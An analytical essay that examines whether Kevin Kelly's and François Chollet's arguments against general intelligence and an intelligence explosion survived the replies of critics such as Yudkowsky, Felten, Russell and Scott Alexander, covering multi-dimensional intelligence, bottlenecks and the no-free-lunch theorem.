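# Have Kevin Kelly and François Chollet answered their critics? The argument that general intelligence does not exist, and its replies

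## What do these sceptics claim, and how can we tell whether they answered their critics?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical event in which machines able to design better machines improve at a rapidly accelerating rate and far surpass human ability. The idea dates from the mid-twentieth century and underlies much of today's worry about artificial intelligence (AI), along with some of the more extravagant hopes for it. In 2017 Kevin Kelly and François Chollet, two well-known writers on technology, argued that the idea rests on a mistake about what intelligence is.

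Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, made his case in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay on his website, The Technium. François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, published "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" later that year. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who had been writing about self-improving AI since the 1990s, answered Chollet's essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Both sceptics and their opponents have said much more about AI since then, so we can ask what happened to each claim after someone raised a serious objection to it. This is a narrower question than who was right.

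### The idea they oppose

The statistician I. J. Good named the intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He had sketched the mechanism in 1959, and Alan Turing had suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", as Luke Muehlhauser recorded in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012).

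He imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and it would be "the last invention that man need ever make". The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set out this argument as premises and a conclusion. He used AI+ for a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ for one that exceeds that human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse.

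1. There will be AI+.
2. If there is AI+, there will be AI++.
3. Therefore there will be AI++.

Premise 2 contains nearly all of Good's idea. Chalmers defended it by arguing that the first AI+ exceeds its creator by some margin, then builds a successor that exceeds it by at least the same margin, and so on until the steps add up to superintelligence. This argument works only if a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Chalmers called this the proportionality thesis and thought it was the most promising part of the argument to challenge.

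If each generation of machines improves on the last by 10 per cent, 49 generations produce a hundredfold gain, which is an explosion. Suppose instead that the gain halves each generation, as in an example Chalmers himself gave, from 10 per cent to 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Machines would still be improving machines, but there would be no explosion, because they would never get more than about 21 per cent above the starting point, however many generations followed.

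General intelligence is the ability to solve problems, or to learn to solve them, across a wide range of domains, though the two sides disagree about how wide. A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work that matters. Good set a stricter standard, since his machine had to beat humans at *all* intellectual activities. Kelly predicted in The Technium that "no one entity will do all we do better". If he is right, Good's machine will never exist, but a superintelligence still could. It might beat everyone at science, engineering and strategy and lose to a few people at judging poetry.

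Recursive self-improvement is a process in which a system's gains in ability help it to make further gains. Good (1962) described two routes. A machine might design a better successor, or, if it were too "selfish" to replace itself, people might let it improve itself, for example by growing larger. Chollet objected that such processes are already all around us, since better manufacturing robots build better manufacturing robots and money makes money. Yudkowsky, in his reply for MIRI, agreed that this is true if the term is defined loosely enough, but pointed out that the neutrons in a nuclear weapon also form a feedback loop, and a very fast one. Recursive self-improvement alone is therefore common, and an intelligence explosion is the special case in which the loop speeds up sharply and continues well past human level.

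### The sceptics' argument

Kelly and Chollet reason from different materials, but their central argument has the same shape.

1. An intelligence explosion requires intelligence to be a general ability, which a machine could have in far greater measure than any human and could increase by working on itself.
2. Intelligence is not that kind of thing.
3. Therefore the prospect of superintelligence, or of an explosion leading to it, is confused or implausible.

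Kelly supports premise 2 by arguing that intelligence is many abilities rather than one quantity (the dimensions argument). Chollet supports it by arguing that intelligence arises from brain, body, surroundings and culture together (the environment argument). He also cites the no-free-lunch theorem, a mathematical result about the limits of any problem-solving method.

Both men also make a bottleneck argument, which does not depend on premise 2. They argue that however much general intelligence a machine has, something else, such as slow experiments or scarce data, will limit how fast it makes progress. Critics therefore have to answer this argument separately from the dimensions argument, and sceptics cannot use it to defend the dimensions argument, though replies on both sides often overlook this.

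### Three conclusions of different strength

The sceptics' conclusion also shifts. The boldest version is that superintelligence is incoherent, like "north of the North Pole", a grammatical phrase that refers to nothing. Kelly wrote in The Technium that "smarter than humans" is "a meaningless concept". Chollet wrote, in a line that MIRI quotes, that "there is no such thing as 'general' intelligence".

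A more modest conclusion is that the idea makes sense but is unlikely to come true. By the end of his essay, Kelly called a singularity (here meaning the intelligence explosion) "highly unlikely, but it is greater than zero". Chollet rejected the explosion more firmly, as his title shows, but he expected civilisation as a whole to create "superhuman AI" one day. He denied only that such an AI could go on to develop something greater than itself. That position requires some way of comparing machines with people, so it fits poorly with the claim that no general intelligence exists.

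Their mildest claim is about speed. Kelly allowed that AI would significantly accelerate discovery but denied "instant progress", because a cell's metabolism runs at its own pace and physicists learn nothing new without a collider. Chollet held that civilisation improves its own problem-solving "at a roughly linear pace" and will continue to with AI's help.

Evidence that progress will be slow does not support the claim that the idea of general intelligence is incoherent. Suppose biologists proved that no machine, however able, could find a treatment for ageing in under twenty years, because people would have to grow old during the trials. That would limit how fast an able machine could get results, but it would assume that such a machine is possible. The difficulty is clearer in Chollet's claim that progress is linear. If we can measure problem-solving ability well enough to say that it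 grows linearly, we can ask whether a machine has more of it than we do.

A sceptic can avoid this problem by tracking many particular abilities and finding that each grows slowly, without adding them up into one number. But Good's side can also do without a single number, as Chalmers did when he restated the explosion argument. His version needs only one capacity, say programming, that improves the ability to build systems with more of that capacity, and a second capacity we care about, say scientific reasoning, that rises along with it. He conceded that whether the two rise together in machines is "far from trivial". Answering that question takes evidence, so a sceptic can't settle it by calling "smarter" meaningless.

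Slow progress is also weaker evidence against superintelligence ever arriving than Kelly's phrasing suggests. Chalmers separated the timing from his main claim and chose cautious figures, taking "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. Kelly's denial that discoveries would pour out within "the minute, hour, day or year" is compatible with that version. It does count against those who expected the last step to take days, as some people did.

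Kelly's bold conclusion seems to undermine his modest one. If "smarter than humans" means nothing, then "a machine smarter than humans is unlikely" means nothing either. The charitable reading is that his small probability expresses his doubt about the bold conclusion, since he admitted that he could be wrong and that somebody might yet discover a universal metric for intelligence. That reading makes him consistent, but his claim about probability then depends entirely on the dimensions argument, with no independent evidence behind it.

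### A yardstick for the replies

Philosophers of science have long asked what separates a healthy response to criticism from a stubborn one. Helen Longino observed in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* that data alone never determine a single theory. People connect data to theories through background assumptions and rarely notice their own, so they need critics who do not share those assumptions. She set four conditions that a community must meet before its agreement counts as knowledge.

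On Longino's account, a community needs public venues for criticism and shared standards to which critics can appeal. It also needs uptake, which means that its beliefs must change over time in response to criticism, since tolerating dissent is not enough. Finally, it needs equality of intellectual authority, so that agreement does not come from power or from shutting people out. Longino later called this equality "tempered" (Rolin 2021), and even the earlier version did not grant everyone equal authority on every matter.

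The conditions fit this dispute reasonably well. Much of the early argument about the singularity took place on internet forums and at workshops outside universities, as Chalmers noted with regret, so an answer on a blog has to count as an answer. A reasonable shared standard is the rule Yudkowsky stated at the start of his reply for MIRI, that an invalid argument for a true conclusion is still a bad argument. Kelly is a journalist, Chollet an engineer and Yudkowsky a researcher at a small institute he founded, but their authority doesn't decide a point of logic. Uptake is the condition that can distinguish these men's later records.

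Uptake alone is too easy to satisfy, because one can always adjust a claim until no objection applies to it. The philosopher Imre Lakatos addressed this problem in *Science and Pseudoscience* (1973) by judging research programmes rather than single theories. A research programme is a succession of theories that share a "hard core" of central theses. Around the core lies a "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions, which scientists may change when predictions fail. Chollet's 2017 remark that AIs were "hyper specialized in extremely narrow tasks" belongs to the belt, because he could keep his central theses even if machines became less specialized.

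Lakatos judges a programme by how its belt changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* defines a programme as theoretically progressive if each new version predicts novel facts that neither its predecessor nor its rivals predicted, and empirically progressive if some of those predictions come true. A programme that fails on either count is degenerating. Lakatos contrasted Edmond Halley, who used Newton's theory to correctly predict a comet's return decades ahead, with Marxists who had expected the first socialist revolution in the most industrial country and explained afterwards why it happened in Russia. But he allowed that new programmes may need decades to get going, and that a person may honestly stay with a degenerating one so long as its record is public.

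Longino's uptake has to cover more than changes of mind. Lee and Schunn describe it as the development of new data, reasons and arguments as well as the modification of beliefs. Putting that together with the plain possibility of no uptake at all, a claim that has met a serious objection can end in one of five ways:

- Withdrawn: its author gives it up.
- Narrowed: its author keeps a weaker or more precise version.
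- Given new evidence: its author keeps it and adds data or arguments that bear on the objection.
- Repeated: its author states it again, with nothing added that meets the objection.
- Left unanswered: its author does not return to the point in public.

Suppose a gardening columnist writes that tomatoes never ripen outdoors in Scotland, and a reader sends her a photograph of ripe ones from a garden in Fife. She might retract the claim, narrow it to gardens without a south-facing wall, or publish ten years of temperature records to argue that the Fife plants had a freak summer. She might also repeat the claim unchanged next spring, or write about roses from then on. Lakatos's work helps us judge the narrowing. Readers can test the claim about south-facing walls in gardens nobody has checked yet. But if she says that *real* tomatoes never ripen in Scotland, and counts any tomato that ripens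 there as not a real one, no evidence could count against her claim.

The method has limits, some of them serious. Longino wrote about communities and Lakatos about long-running programmes, so applying their ideas to two essayists goes beyond their original purpose. The philosopher Justin Biddle has objected that Longino's account presupposes individuals completely open to any criticism, a reading that Eigi (2015) disputes in *On the social nature of objectivity*. Nobody is that open, and an author who answers only three of ten critics should not be judged to have failed. The five outcomes describe how a claim fared in argument, but we still have to judge the argument itself, because a repeated claim may be true and the objection to it may be poor.

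When a sceptic doesn't reply to a critic, it is hard to tell why. Chollet complained on Twitter that his essay had drawn only "braindead arguments and insults", so he had evidently looked at some responses and thought them not worth answering. If he didn't answer a later critic, he might have thought the same of that criticism, never seen it, or been busy. It is just as hard to tell why a sceptic changed his mind. AI systems in 2026 do many things that those of 2017 could not, so a sceptic who revises his view may have been persuaded by that progress and not by Yudkowsky. To credit a critic, we need more specific evidence, such as a revision in which the sceptic mentions the objection or adopts its terms.

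The believers should be held to the same standard. Chalmers reports that Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000 and that Yudkowsky, in 1996, expected a singularity by 2021. Good's date passed without such a machine. Yudkowsky's essay had been labelled "obsolete" for years before 2021, and he no longer endorsed the estimate, so it counts as a withdrawn claim in the sense above. The believers can be vague too. In a piece at the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Massimo Pigliucci complained that Chalmers refused in a talk to define AI, AI+ or AI++. Chalmers's published paper does define them, but in terms of being more or less "intelligent", the word Kelly and Chollet dispute. A journal symposium on that paper drew 26 contributions, and Chalmers responded in *The Singularity: A Reply*, concentrating on those that had engaged with his argument in detail.

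## If intelligence has many dimensions, is "smarter than humans" meaningless?

Kelly published his essay in the online magazine Backchannel on 25 April 2017. He argued that the fear of a takeover by superhuman AI rests on five assumptions for which nobody has evidence, and he set five claims of his own against them, which he called heresies:

1. Intelligence has more than one dimension, so "smarter than humans" means nothing.
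2. Humans do not have general-purpose minds, and AIs won't have them either.
3. Cost will limit how far anyone can emulate human thinking in another medium, such as silicon.
4. No dimension of intelligence is infinite.
5. Intelligence is only one of the things that progress needs.

Only claim 1 would make superintelligence incoherent. The others are about how likely, costly, large or useful it would be.

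Kelly hedged all this. Besides granting that a singularity was possible and that AI would speed up discovery, he wrote in The Technium that superhuman AI was a remote existential threat worth considering, and that engineers should build friendly AI with values that match ours. He compared the risk to an asteroid strike, which justifies supporting an asteroid-defence foundation but shouldn't govern how we plan cities. The computer scientist Stuart Russell disagreed about the odds. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), he imagined an asteroid already on course to hit the Earth in 2069 and asked whether we would wait until 2068 to start work.

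### No ladder of minds

Kelly criticized a graph in *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that places minds on one rising line from small animals to geniuses. In The Technium, he compared this line to the old picture of evolution as a ladder with humans at the top. He argued that cockroaches are as highly evolved as we are, because every living species descends from an equally long chain of successful ancestors. Likewise, he argued, nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence, because zoologists have many measures for many types of cognition but no single measure of the whole. For example, a squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could do.

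He saw machines in the same way. A calculator is already better than us at arithmetic and a search engine is better at memory, but we call neither superhuman. Aeroplanes fly in a way that no bird does, and Kelly expected AIs to think in ways that no animal does. He thought that when such a mind solves a problem we couldn't, we should call it different rather than smarter.

The comparison with evolution proves less than it seems to. All species are equally evolved in the sense that their lineages are equally old, but equally old lineages can still produce very unequal animals, such as the cheetah and the tortoise. Nobody can put all those animals in order, which is good evidence against a single ranking of every mind. Claim 1 requires the much stronger conclusion that no mind can ever count as smarter than a human one.

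### What dominance settles

*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* (2017), a post on the blog of Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, attacked that step. Its author was almost certainly the computer scientist Ed Felten, a regular contributor, since a commenter addressed him as "Ed". His example was playing centre field in baseball, which takes several separate skills, such as running, throwing and hitting. Every major-league centre fielder is vastly better at it than he is, because they all beat him at every one of those skills.

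We can turn the example into a definition. One mind *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. Here are some invented scores out of ten:

| | Memory for places | Reasoning | Social judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squirrel | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Human | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| AI A | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| AI B | 10 | 10 | 6 |

AI A dominates the human and the squirrel. We can see this by checking who does better in each column, without adding up the scores or deciding how much memory is worth in units of reasoning. "Smarter than humans" therefore has at least one clear meaning however many dimensions intelligence has, and claim 1 is false as Kelly stated it.

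A reader of the CITP post reasonably asked whether we know the components of intelligence as well as we know the skills a centre fielder needs, which we can measure quite objectively. Kelly thinks we don't, since he expects us to discover more modes of cognition. If he is right, we could never be certain that a machine dominated us, because it might be worse at something missing from our list. But "this machine beats us at everything" would still be meaningful, just as "there are no mice in this house" is meaningful despite being hard to verify.

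More broadly, Felten argues in the Princeton post that superintelligence could exist even if all five of Kelly's claims were true, because a machine doesn't need to be humanlike or unlimited to outperform us. He thought it almost certain that machines would eventually do so. But he didn't believe in an intelligence explosion. In a later series for the same blog, he described himself as a "Singularity skeptic" and titled one instalment "Why Self-Improvement Isn't Enough". Someone can therefore doubt that self-improvement will cause runaway growth in intelligence and still think Kelly's first claim is mistaken.

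This reply is compatible with part of Kelly's picture. Felten wrote that if machine intelligence stays multi-dimensional, machines will overtake us in one dimension after another, and there will be no single date on which they become smarter than us. In the meantime, machines will be ahead on some dimensions and people on others.

### When the profiles cross

AI B in the table is better than the human at memory and reasoning but worse at social judgement. Neither dominates the other, so the definition doesn't rank them. It also doesn't rank the human and the squirrel, which is a reason to doubt that dominance is the only meaning of "smarter".

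Russell made this point using chimpanzees. They probably have better short-term memory than we do, even for sequences of digits, so by Kelly's reasoning humans are not smarter than chimpanzees. Russell observed that this is little comfort to chimpanzees, since they survive only because we allow it. Some advantages matter more than others in determining who ends up in control, and a good memory for digits has not given chimpanzees much control. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence doesn't require surpassing humans on every dimension either, and a reader quoted it against Kelly in the discussion of Boing Boing's *Kevin Kelly*.

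We could rank crossing profiles by giving each dimension a weight. Suppose social judgement gets a weight of *w* and the other two dimensions share the rest equally. The human then scores 6 + *w* and AI B scores 10 − 4*w*, so AI B scores higher as long as social judgement gets less than 80 per cent of the weight. If we weight memory for places in the same way, the squirrel beats the human only if that memory gets more than about 57 per cent, and few people would give it that much.

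This is a weaker kind of answer than dominance, because it depends on the scales as well as the order. If we marked social judgement out of 100, with the human scoring 70 and AI B 60, the human would pull ahead once social judgement had a weight of about 29 per cent. Nothing in nature determines which scale or weights to use. Kelly's claim does hold here, where each mind is better than the other on some dimension and no purpose is stated. Even Russell called it "quite meaningless" to compare the intelligence of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, with that of Google's search engine. Once we name a purpose, such as designing computer chips, the question of which is smarter usually has an answer.

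How often two minds' profiles cross, with each mind better at something, depends on whether abilities are correlated. If abilities were independent, one of two randomly chosen minds would be better at both of two abilities half the time. With ten abilities, one mind would be better at all of them in only about one comparison in 500. With the hundreds of dimensions that Kelly imagines, this would almost never happen.

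The blogger Scott Alexander argued that abilities do go together in Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023). He was answering a critic on Twitter, not Kelly, but his argument applies directly to claim 1. He compares intelligence to physical strength. We can say that Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother without believing in a mysterious essence of Strength. The statement is shorthand for many smaller claims about lifting, wrestling and gripping, which are likely to be true or false together. We can't say whether Tyson is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger, because one might win at boxing and the other at lifting weights, but the word is still useful. It would stop being useful if arm strength were unrelated to grip strength or to winning fights.

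Alexander then cited two correlations. A correlation of 0 means that two measures have no tendency to rise together, and 1 means that they rise in perfect step. Scores on the verbal and mathematical parts of the SAT, the American college admission test, correlate at 0.72, and grip strength in a person's two hands correlates at 0.76. So the case for "intelligence" as a useful word looks about as good as the case for "strength".

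Alexander's figure makes the dominance problem much smaller. If scores follow the usual bell curve, a correlation of 0.72 means that one student beats the other on both parts of the SAT in about 76 per cent of random pairs, compared with 50 per cent if the two parts were unrelated. With ten abilities, each correlating with every other at 0.72, one person would beat another at all ten in roughly 37 per cent of pairs, compared with one pair in 500 if the abilities were unrelated. The 37 per cent is probably too high, because both halves of the SAT test schooling and a wider set of abilities would probably correlate less strongly. Still, counting dimensions, as Kelly does, doesn't tell us how often "smarter" will apply, because that also depends on how strongly the dimensions correlate.

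Astral Codex Ten cites work by the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and others, which suggests that an animal's general ability depends fairly directly on its number of neurons, perhaps with some help from a long childhood. Alexander sets aside animals with special instincts, such as birds that navigate by instinct. Kelly could reply that this exception covers his squirrel example and many other animals. Still, the rough order from frogs to cows to chimpanzees to humans is some evidence of a line, and Kelly wrote that there was none.

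The correlations between abilities are less reliable for machines. Alexander claimed that people, animals or artefacts that are better at the maths part of the SAT are also better at the verbal part. GPT-4 did beat GPT-2 and GPT-3 at both. But a program that only solves equations would beat most people at the maths and score nothing on the verbal part, so the pattern holds only for some families of machines. Human abilities also correlate partly because of factors like nutrition and lead exposure, which don't affect software.

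*Contra Alexander on the Bitter Lesson and IQ*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, similarly objects that AI models are made up of several distinct functions, so we have to break up the concept of intelligence when we discuss them. The same discussion includes a suggestion in Alexander's favour, that the amount of computation may play the role in AI that the general factor *g* plays in people. *g* is a statistical summary of the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. If more computation improves most functions together, a model made up of several functions can still be better or worse overall.

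Alexander claimed less than some of his readers assumed. He answered "Maybe not" to the question of whether a machine would be smarter than us in every way, and added that humans don't beat chimpanzees in every way either. He also said he had shown only that an intelligence explosion is *coherent*, and illustrated this with a box of steroids whose lid is so tight that only someone already strong can open it and become stronger. He counted the invention of writing and iodine supplements as intelligence explosions that have already happened, but this uses "explosion" so loosely that Kelly could accept the claim. A reader of Astral Codex Ten replied that the essay had established only that intelligence can increase over time, which leaves open whether it will explode "in the scary sense".

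Kelly's warning against treating intelligence as a single thing still stands. A writer for The New Atlantis who was no great fan of his futurism praised his essay for exposing this "false reification". Alexander gives the same warning when he says that anyone who insists Tyson is objectively stronger than Schwarzenegger has taken the concept of strength too far.

### Specialists, generalists and budgets

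Claim 2 depends on the engineering rule that you can't optimise everything at once. Kelly wrote in The Technium that a general-purpose mind would resemble a Swiss Army knife, doing many jobs tolerably but none very well, so specialised agents would outperform it at each one. He added that human minds are specialised too, and sit in a corner of the space of possible minds because evolution shaped them for survival on this planet.

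The rule holds when budgets are equal. Suppose that skill at a task depends on how much computing and training a system devotes to it. Fifty specialists use 100 units each, one on chess, one on translation and so on. A generalist has 10,000 units, loses a fifth of them to the difficulty of doing everything in one system, and divides the rest equally among the fifty tasks. That leaves 160 units per task, so the generalist beats all fifty specialists. It would do so with any budget above 6,250 units.

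If each specialist instead gets 200 units, the specialists' total budget equals the generalist's, and each wins at its own task, 200 to 160. So Kelly's rule implies that a specialist will probably beat a generalist that puts the same resources into the specialist's task. But his argument requires that a generalist lose to humans, and the rule doesn't imply that. Our brains run on about 20 watts, as a reader of Astral Codex Ten noted, and on Kelly's account they have to cover many kinds of thinking with that power. An AI can have a much larger budget. It can also call on a specialist when it needs one and get most of the benefit of being that specialist, as a person does with a calculator.

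Generality may not even carry the penalty I assumed in the example above, if skills learned for one task help with another. Alexander emphasised this in Astral Codex Ten, citing the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "Bitter Lesson" that attempts to program understanding into AI by hand tend to lose to general methods with more computing power and data. Frederick Jelinek, a specialist in language processing, had joked that his speech recogniser improved every time he fired a linguist. Alexander's history is a little too simple, and he qualified his statement that OpenAI had used no insights from linguistics with "AFAIK" (as far as I know). But Kelly's rule would not have led anyone to expect GPT-4 to succeed across so many subjects.

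The rule matters more when two abilities conflict by design and more resources can't provide both. For example, a mind that always answers instantly can't also always deliberate for an hour. Kelly would need to show that the abilities that matter conflict in this way, and the Swiss Army knife is only an analogy. His other analogy is that, two centuries after the industrial revolution, no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. This was true when he wrote it, but it may only show that nobody had a good reason to build such a machine.

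### Silicon and the limits of intelligence

Kelly's third claim starts from the Church–Turing thesis, which he dates to 1950, though Alonzo Church and Alan Turing published it in 1936. The thesis holds, roughly, that any general-purpose computer can carry out any computation that another can. Kelly replied in The Technium that this is true only if we ignore limits on time and memory. When a computation has to run in real time, he argued, the material it runs on matters. He concluded that only something very like wet human tissue will produce very humanlike thought, and that growing such tissue would cost more than making a human, which takes nine months.

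Matching human thinking at human speed on a computer is a real practical problem. One reader of Astral Codex Ten noted that processors run about ten million times faster than neurons fire. Another replied that a brain has about 100 billion neurons and a large supercomputer about a million processors, so each processor must do the work of 100,000 neurons in turn. That cuts the speed advantage from ten million to about a hundred, before counting the thousand or more operations it may take to imitate one neuron for one cycle. He still thought a computer that matched human thinking at human speed was plausible in the near term, with a hundredfold speed-up further off. These are rough figures from a comment thread, but they suggest that the task needs a lot of computing power, not that only biological tissue can do it.

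The claim does little to weaken the case for superintelligence, because an AI doesn't have to emulate a human to outperform one. Kelly himself expects silicon to produce big, complex and unhuman minds.

In claim 4, Kelly observed that temperature, space, time and speed are all finite, inferred that intelligence is finite too, and asked why the limit couldn't be us. Russell listed the argument that nothing physical is infinite among those that "hardly merit refutation". Even if intelligence has a limit, that limit may be far above human intelligence. The speed of light, for example, is finite but about 30 million times the speed of the fastest sprinter.

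Kelly's question about where the limit lies is a better objection. If humans were near the maximum on every dimension, nothing could beat us by much, and superintelligence would be impossible. But Kelly himself describes a squirrel that beats us at remembering places and machines that beat us at arithmetic, so we are not at the limit on those dimensions. Several readers of Astral Codex Ten added that evolution selects for reproduction, so it would be a strange coincidence if it had also pushed human thinking to the highest level possible. Neither point shows how much room for improvement is left in, say, scientific reasoning. One of those readers expected intelligence to follow an S-shaped curve, which rises steeply and then flattens, but doubted that we are at the top.

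Instead of a single scale, Kelly offers a list of possible minds. Some are slow with vast memories, some are hives of many smaller minds, and one is "capable of creating a greater mind that can create a yet greater mind, etc." The last is I. J. Good's chain of machines. Kelly evidently understands what "greater" means there, although under claim 1 he should not have used the word.

### Thinkism

The fifth claim is Kelly's bottleneck argument. He calls the belief that intelligence alone drives progress "thinkism", a word he introduced in The Technium's *Thinkism* (2008). He was arguing against a scenario in which an AI takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours, solves protein folding in a few more, orders custom proteins by post and has working nanotechnology within days. He imagined a smarter-than-human AI arriving in 2045 and said that "not much" would happen the next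 day.

His reason was that nobody can work out how cells age, or build a working fusion reactor, just by reading everything already written and thinking hard about it. In the 2017 essay he expanded his remarks on simulation, arguing that a model runs faster than the thing it represents only because it leaves something out, so scientists must check it against the real thing, at the real thing's pace. He also applied the argument to Good's loop, since inventing a better mind would take data, experiments and trial and error.

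*Think Twice* (2013), a long reply to the 2008 post, lists four ways round this: run experiments faster, run them more efficiently, run many at once, and choose better ones. The last two seem to me the strongest, because they work even if Kelly is right that a cell's metabolism can't be sped up. The reply suggests that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one would need a thousand to learn. If each experiment takes a month and a laboratory can run ten at a time, a thousand take 100 months and ten take one. The saving shrinks if each experiment depends on the result of the one before, since even ten would then take ten months.

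The historical examples in *Think Twice* are suggestive but uneven. Ancient peoples had the materials for a hot-air balloon, and people had lenses for many centuries before anyone made a good microscope, so sometimes an invention is delayed only because nobody has thought of it. *Think Twice* also claims that the Second World War led to the invention of radar, jet aircraft and general-purpose computers within six years, and guesses that innovation ran at three or four times its earlier rate. But Britain had working radar stations before the war, and a German jet flew days before it began. Even if the guess is right, Kelly was willing to grant that sort of acceleration.

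Some readers of *Think Twice* partly agreed with Kelly. In the LessWrong discussion, one agreed that superintelligence would probably be a big deal but expected the slowest parts of civilisation to hold the rest back. He gave the example of the Large Hadron Collider, since particle accelerators don't improve nearly as steadily as computer chips. He and Kelly could both reject the scenario of nanotechnology within days, even if they disagreed about how slow those parts are.

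Kelly made this argument against thinkism in 2008 without claiming that "smarter than us" is meaningless. He wrote in The Technium that nothing in the universe seemed to prevent a machine as smart as us, or probably one smarter than us, and he thought it "very possible" that such an intelligence would emerge by 2045 or long before. In his 2017 essay, he repeated much of the argument almost word for word, but first added the claim that a machine smarter than humans is a meaningless idea.

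## Does the no-free-lunch theorem rule out general intelligence?

Kelly relied mostly on analogies, but Chollet appealed to a proof. In a passage of his 2017 essay that MIRI quotes, he denied that general intelligence exists and said "we know this for a fact via the 'no free lunch' theorem". He took the theorem to mean that no problem-solving algorithm can outperform chance across all possible problems, and he concluded that intelligence "can only be understood with respect to a specific problem". On this view, octopuses are good at being octopuses and humans at being human, but neither has a general ability.

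If the theorem rules out general intelligence, no advance in engineering will produce it. Everyone in this dispute accepts the mathematics, but they disagree about whether it implies anything about minds in the real world.

### Boxes and coins

In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997), Wolpert and Macready compared search methods. As an example, suppose you have 1,000 closed boxes, each containing a whole number from 1 to 10, and you want to find a high number. After opening each box, you use a search method to choose which to open next. A "problem" is one way of filling the boxes, so there are 10 to the power of 1,000 problems. Wolpert and Macready proved that if every problem has equal weight, all methods do equally well on average for the same number of boxes opened.

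This happens because you can't learn anything about the closed boxes from the open ones. Whatever you have found so far, the next box contains a 10 in exactly a tenth of the remaining possibilities. Someone who looks near the highest number found so far therefore does no better on average than someone who looks near the lowest. Each method does well on some problems, but its poor results on the others cancel out the gain.

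The theorem compares methods that open the same number of boxes, and Wolpert and Macready explicitly left out the time a search takes. Even in this patternless world, opening five boxes gives you a 41 per cent chance of finding a 10, while opening fifty gives you more than 99 per cent. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a machine that searches ten times as fast as we do and would usually do better than us in the same time.

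Wolpert had already published similar theorems about learning, where the task is to predict new cases from old ones. Three coin flips illustrate how they work. Suppose the eight possible sequences are equally likely: HHH, HHT, HTH, HTT, THH, THT, TTH and TTT. Two of them start with two heads, and the third flip is heads in one and tails in the other, so seeing two heads doesn't help us predict the third flip. The same is true of the other three openings. There are 16 possible rules for predicting the third flip from the first two, and each is right for exactly four of the eight sequences.

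Suppose instead that the coin has a fixed but unknown chance of landing heads, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Averaged over all those values, the chance of two heads in a row is 1/3 and the chance of three is 1/4. The chance of a third head after two is therefore 1/4 divided by 1/3, or 3/4. More generally, the chance that the next flip is heads after *M* heads and *N* tails is (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession.

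| First two flips | Chance of heads next, all sequences equally likely | Chance of heads next, coin of unknown bias |
|---|---|---|
| HH | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| HT or TH | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| TT | 1/2 | 1/4 |

All eight sequences are still possible, but HHH and TTT now have a weight of 1/4 each and the other six have 1/12 each. That is enough to give us a free lunch, because the 16 rules are no longer equally good. Someone who bets on a third matching flip whenever the first two match will be right two-thirds of the time overall, and someone who bets against it will be right one-third of the time.

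Yudkowsky used the same comparison in his reply for MIRI. He pointed out that if you consider all sequences equally likely and then see a thousand heads in a row, you must still put the chance of another head at one half. Laplace's rule gives 1,001/1,002.

In a remark that MIRI quotes, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the theorem a trivial statement about "random instances of an optimization problem", and said that citing it to show anything useful about the limits of AI "is not a promising sign". "Trivial" is unfair to Wolpert, who drew some subtle conclusions from his theorems, but Aaronson was right about the random instances. Nearly all possible sequences have no pattern. By a standard result that *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) cites, at most about one in 500,000 sequences of a given length has a description at least 20 bits shorter than the sequence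 itself. An average over all possible problems is therefore almost entirely an average over noise. Wolpert and Macready thought it "certainly true" that the problems people face in practice are not spread evenly across all possible problems.

### From a fixed guess to Solomonoff induction

Chollet could accept all this and still maintain that each learner suits its own kind of problem, so that none is more general than another. Yudkowsky answered by putting four predictors in order:

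1. A fixed forecast of 73 per cent heads, which is ideal for one particular coin.
2. Laplace's rule, which can learn the bias of any coin.
3. A human, who can also spot patterns such as HTTHTTHTT, where Laplace's rule would only ever learn that a third of the flips are heads.
4. Solomonoff induction, which can learn any pattern that a computer program can generate.

Each predictor after the first can handle nearly everything the previous one can, and much more, with surprisingly little loss of accuracy. If the coin lands heads 73 per cent of the time, Laplace's rule gives roughly the right forecast within a dozen flips and is very close after a couple of hundred. If the coin lands heads only 7 per cent of the time, someone who trusts the fixed forecast will keep betting on heads and lose 93 per cent of the bets, while someone using Laplace's rule will soon switch to tails. The generalist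 makes only a few extra mistakes at the start when doing the specialist's own job, whereas Kelly's Swiss Army knife analogy implies that it should do noticeably worse.

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, applies this idea to every computer program that could have produced the data so far. It gives each program a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, then predicts by adding up the weights of the programs that agree on what comes next. Suppose a thousand coin flips have all come up heads. One program prints heads forever, and another prints a thousand heads and then switches to tails. If the second program needs ten extra bits to specify when to switch, it gets 1/1,024 of the first one's weight, so the prediction is heads.

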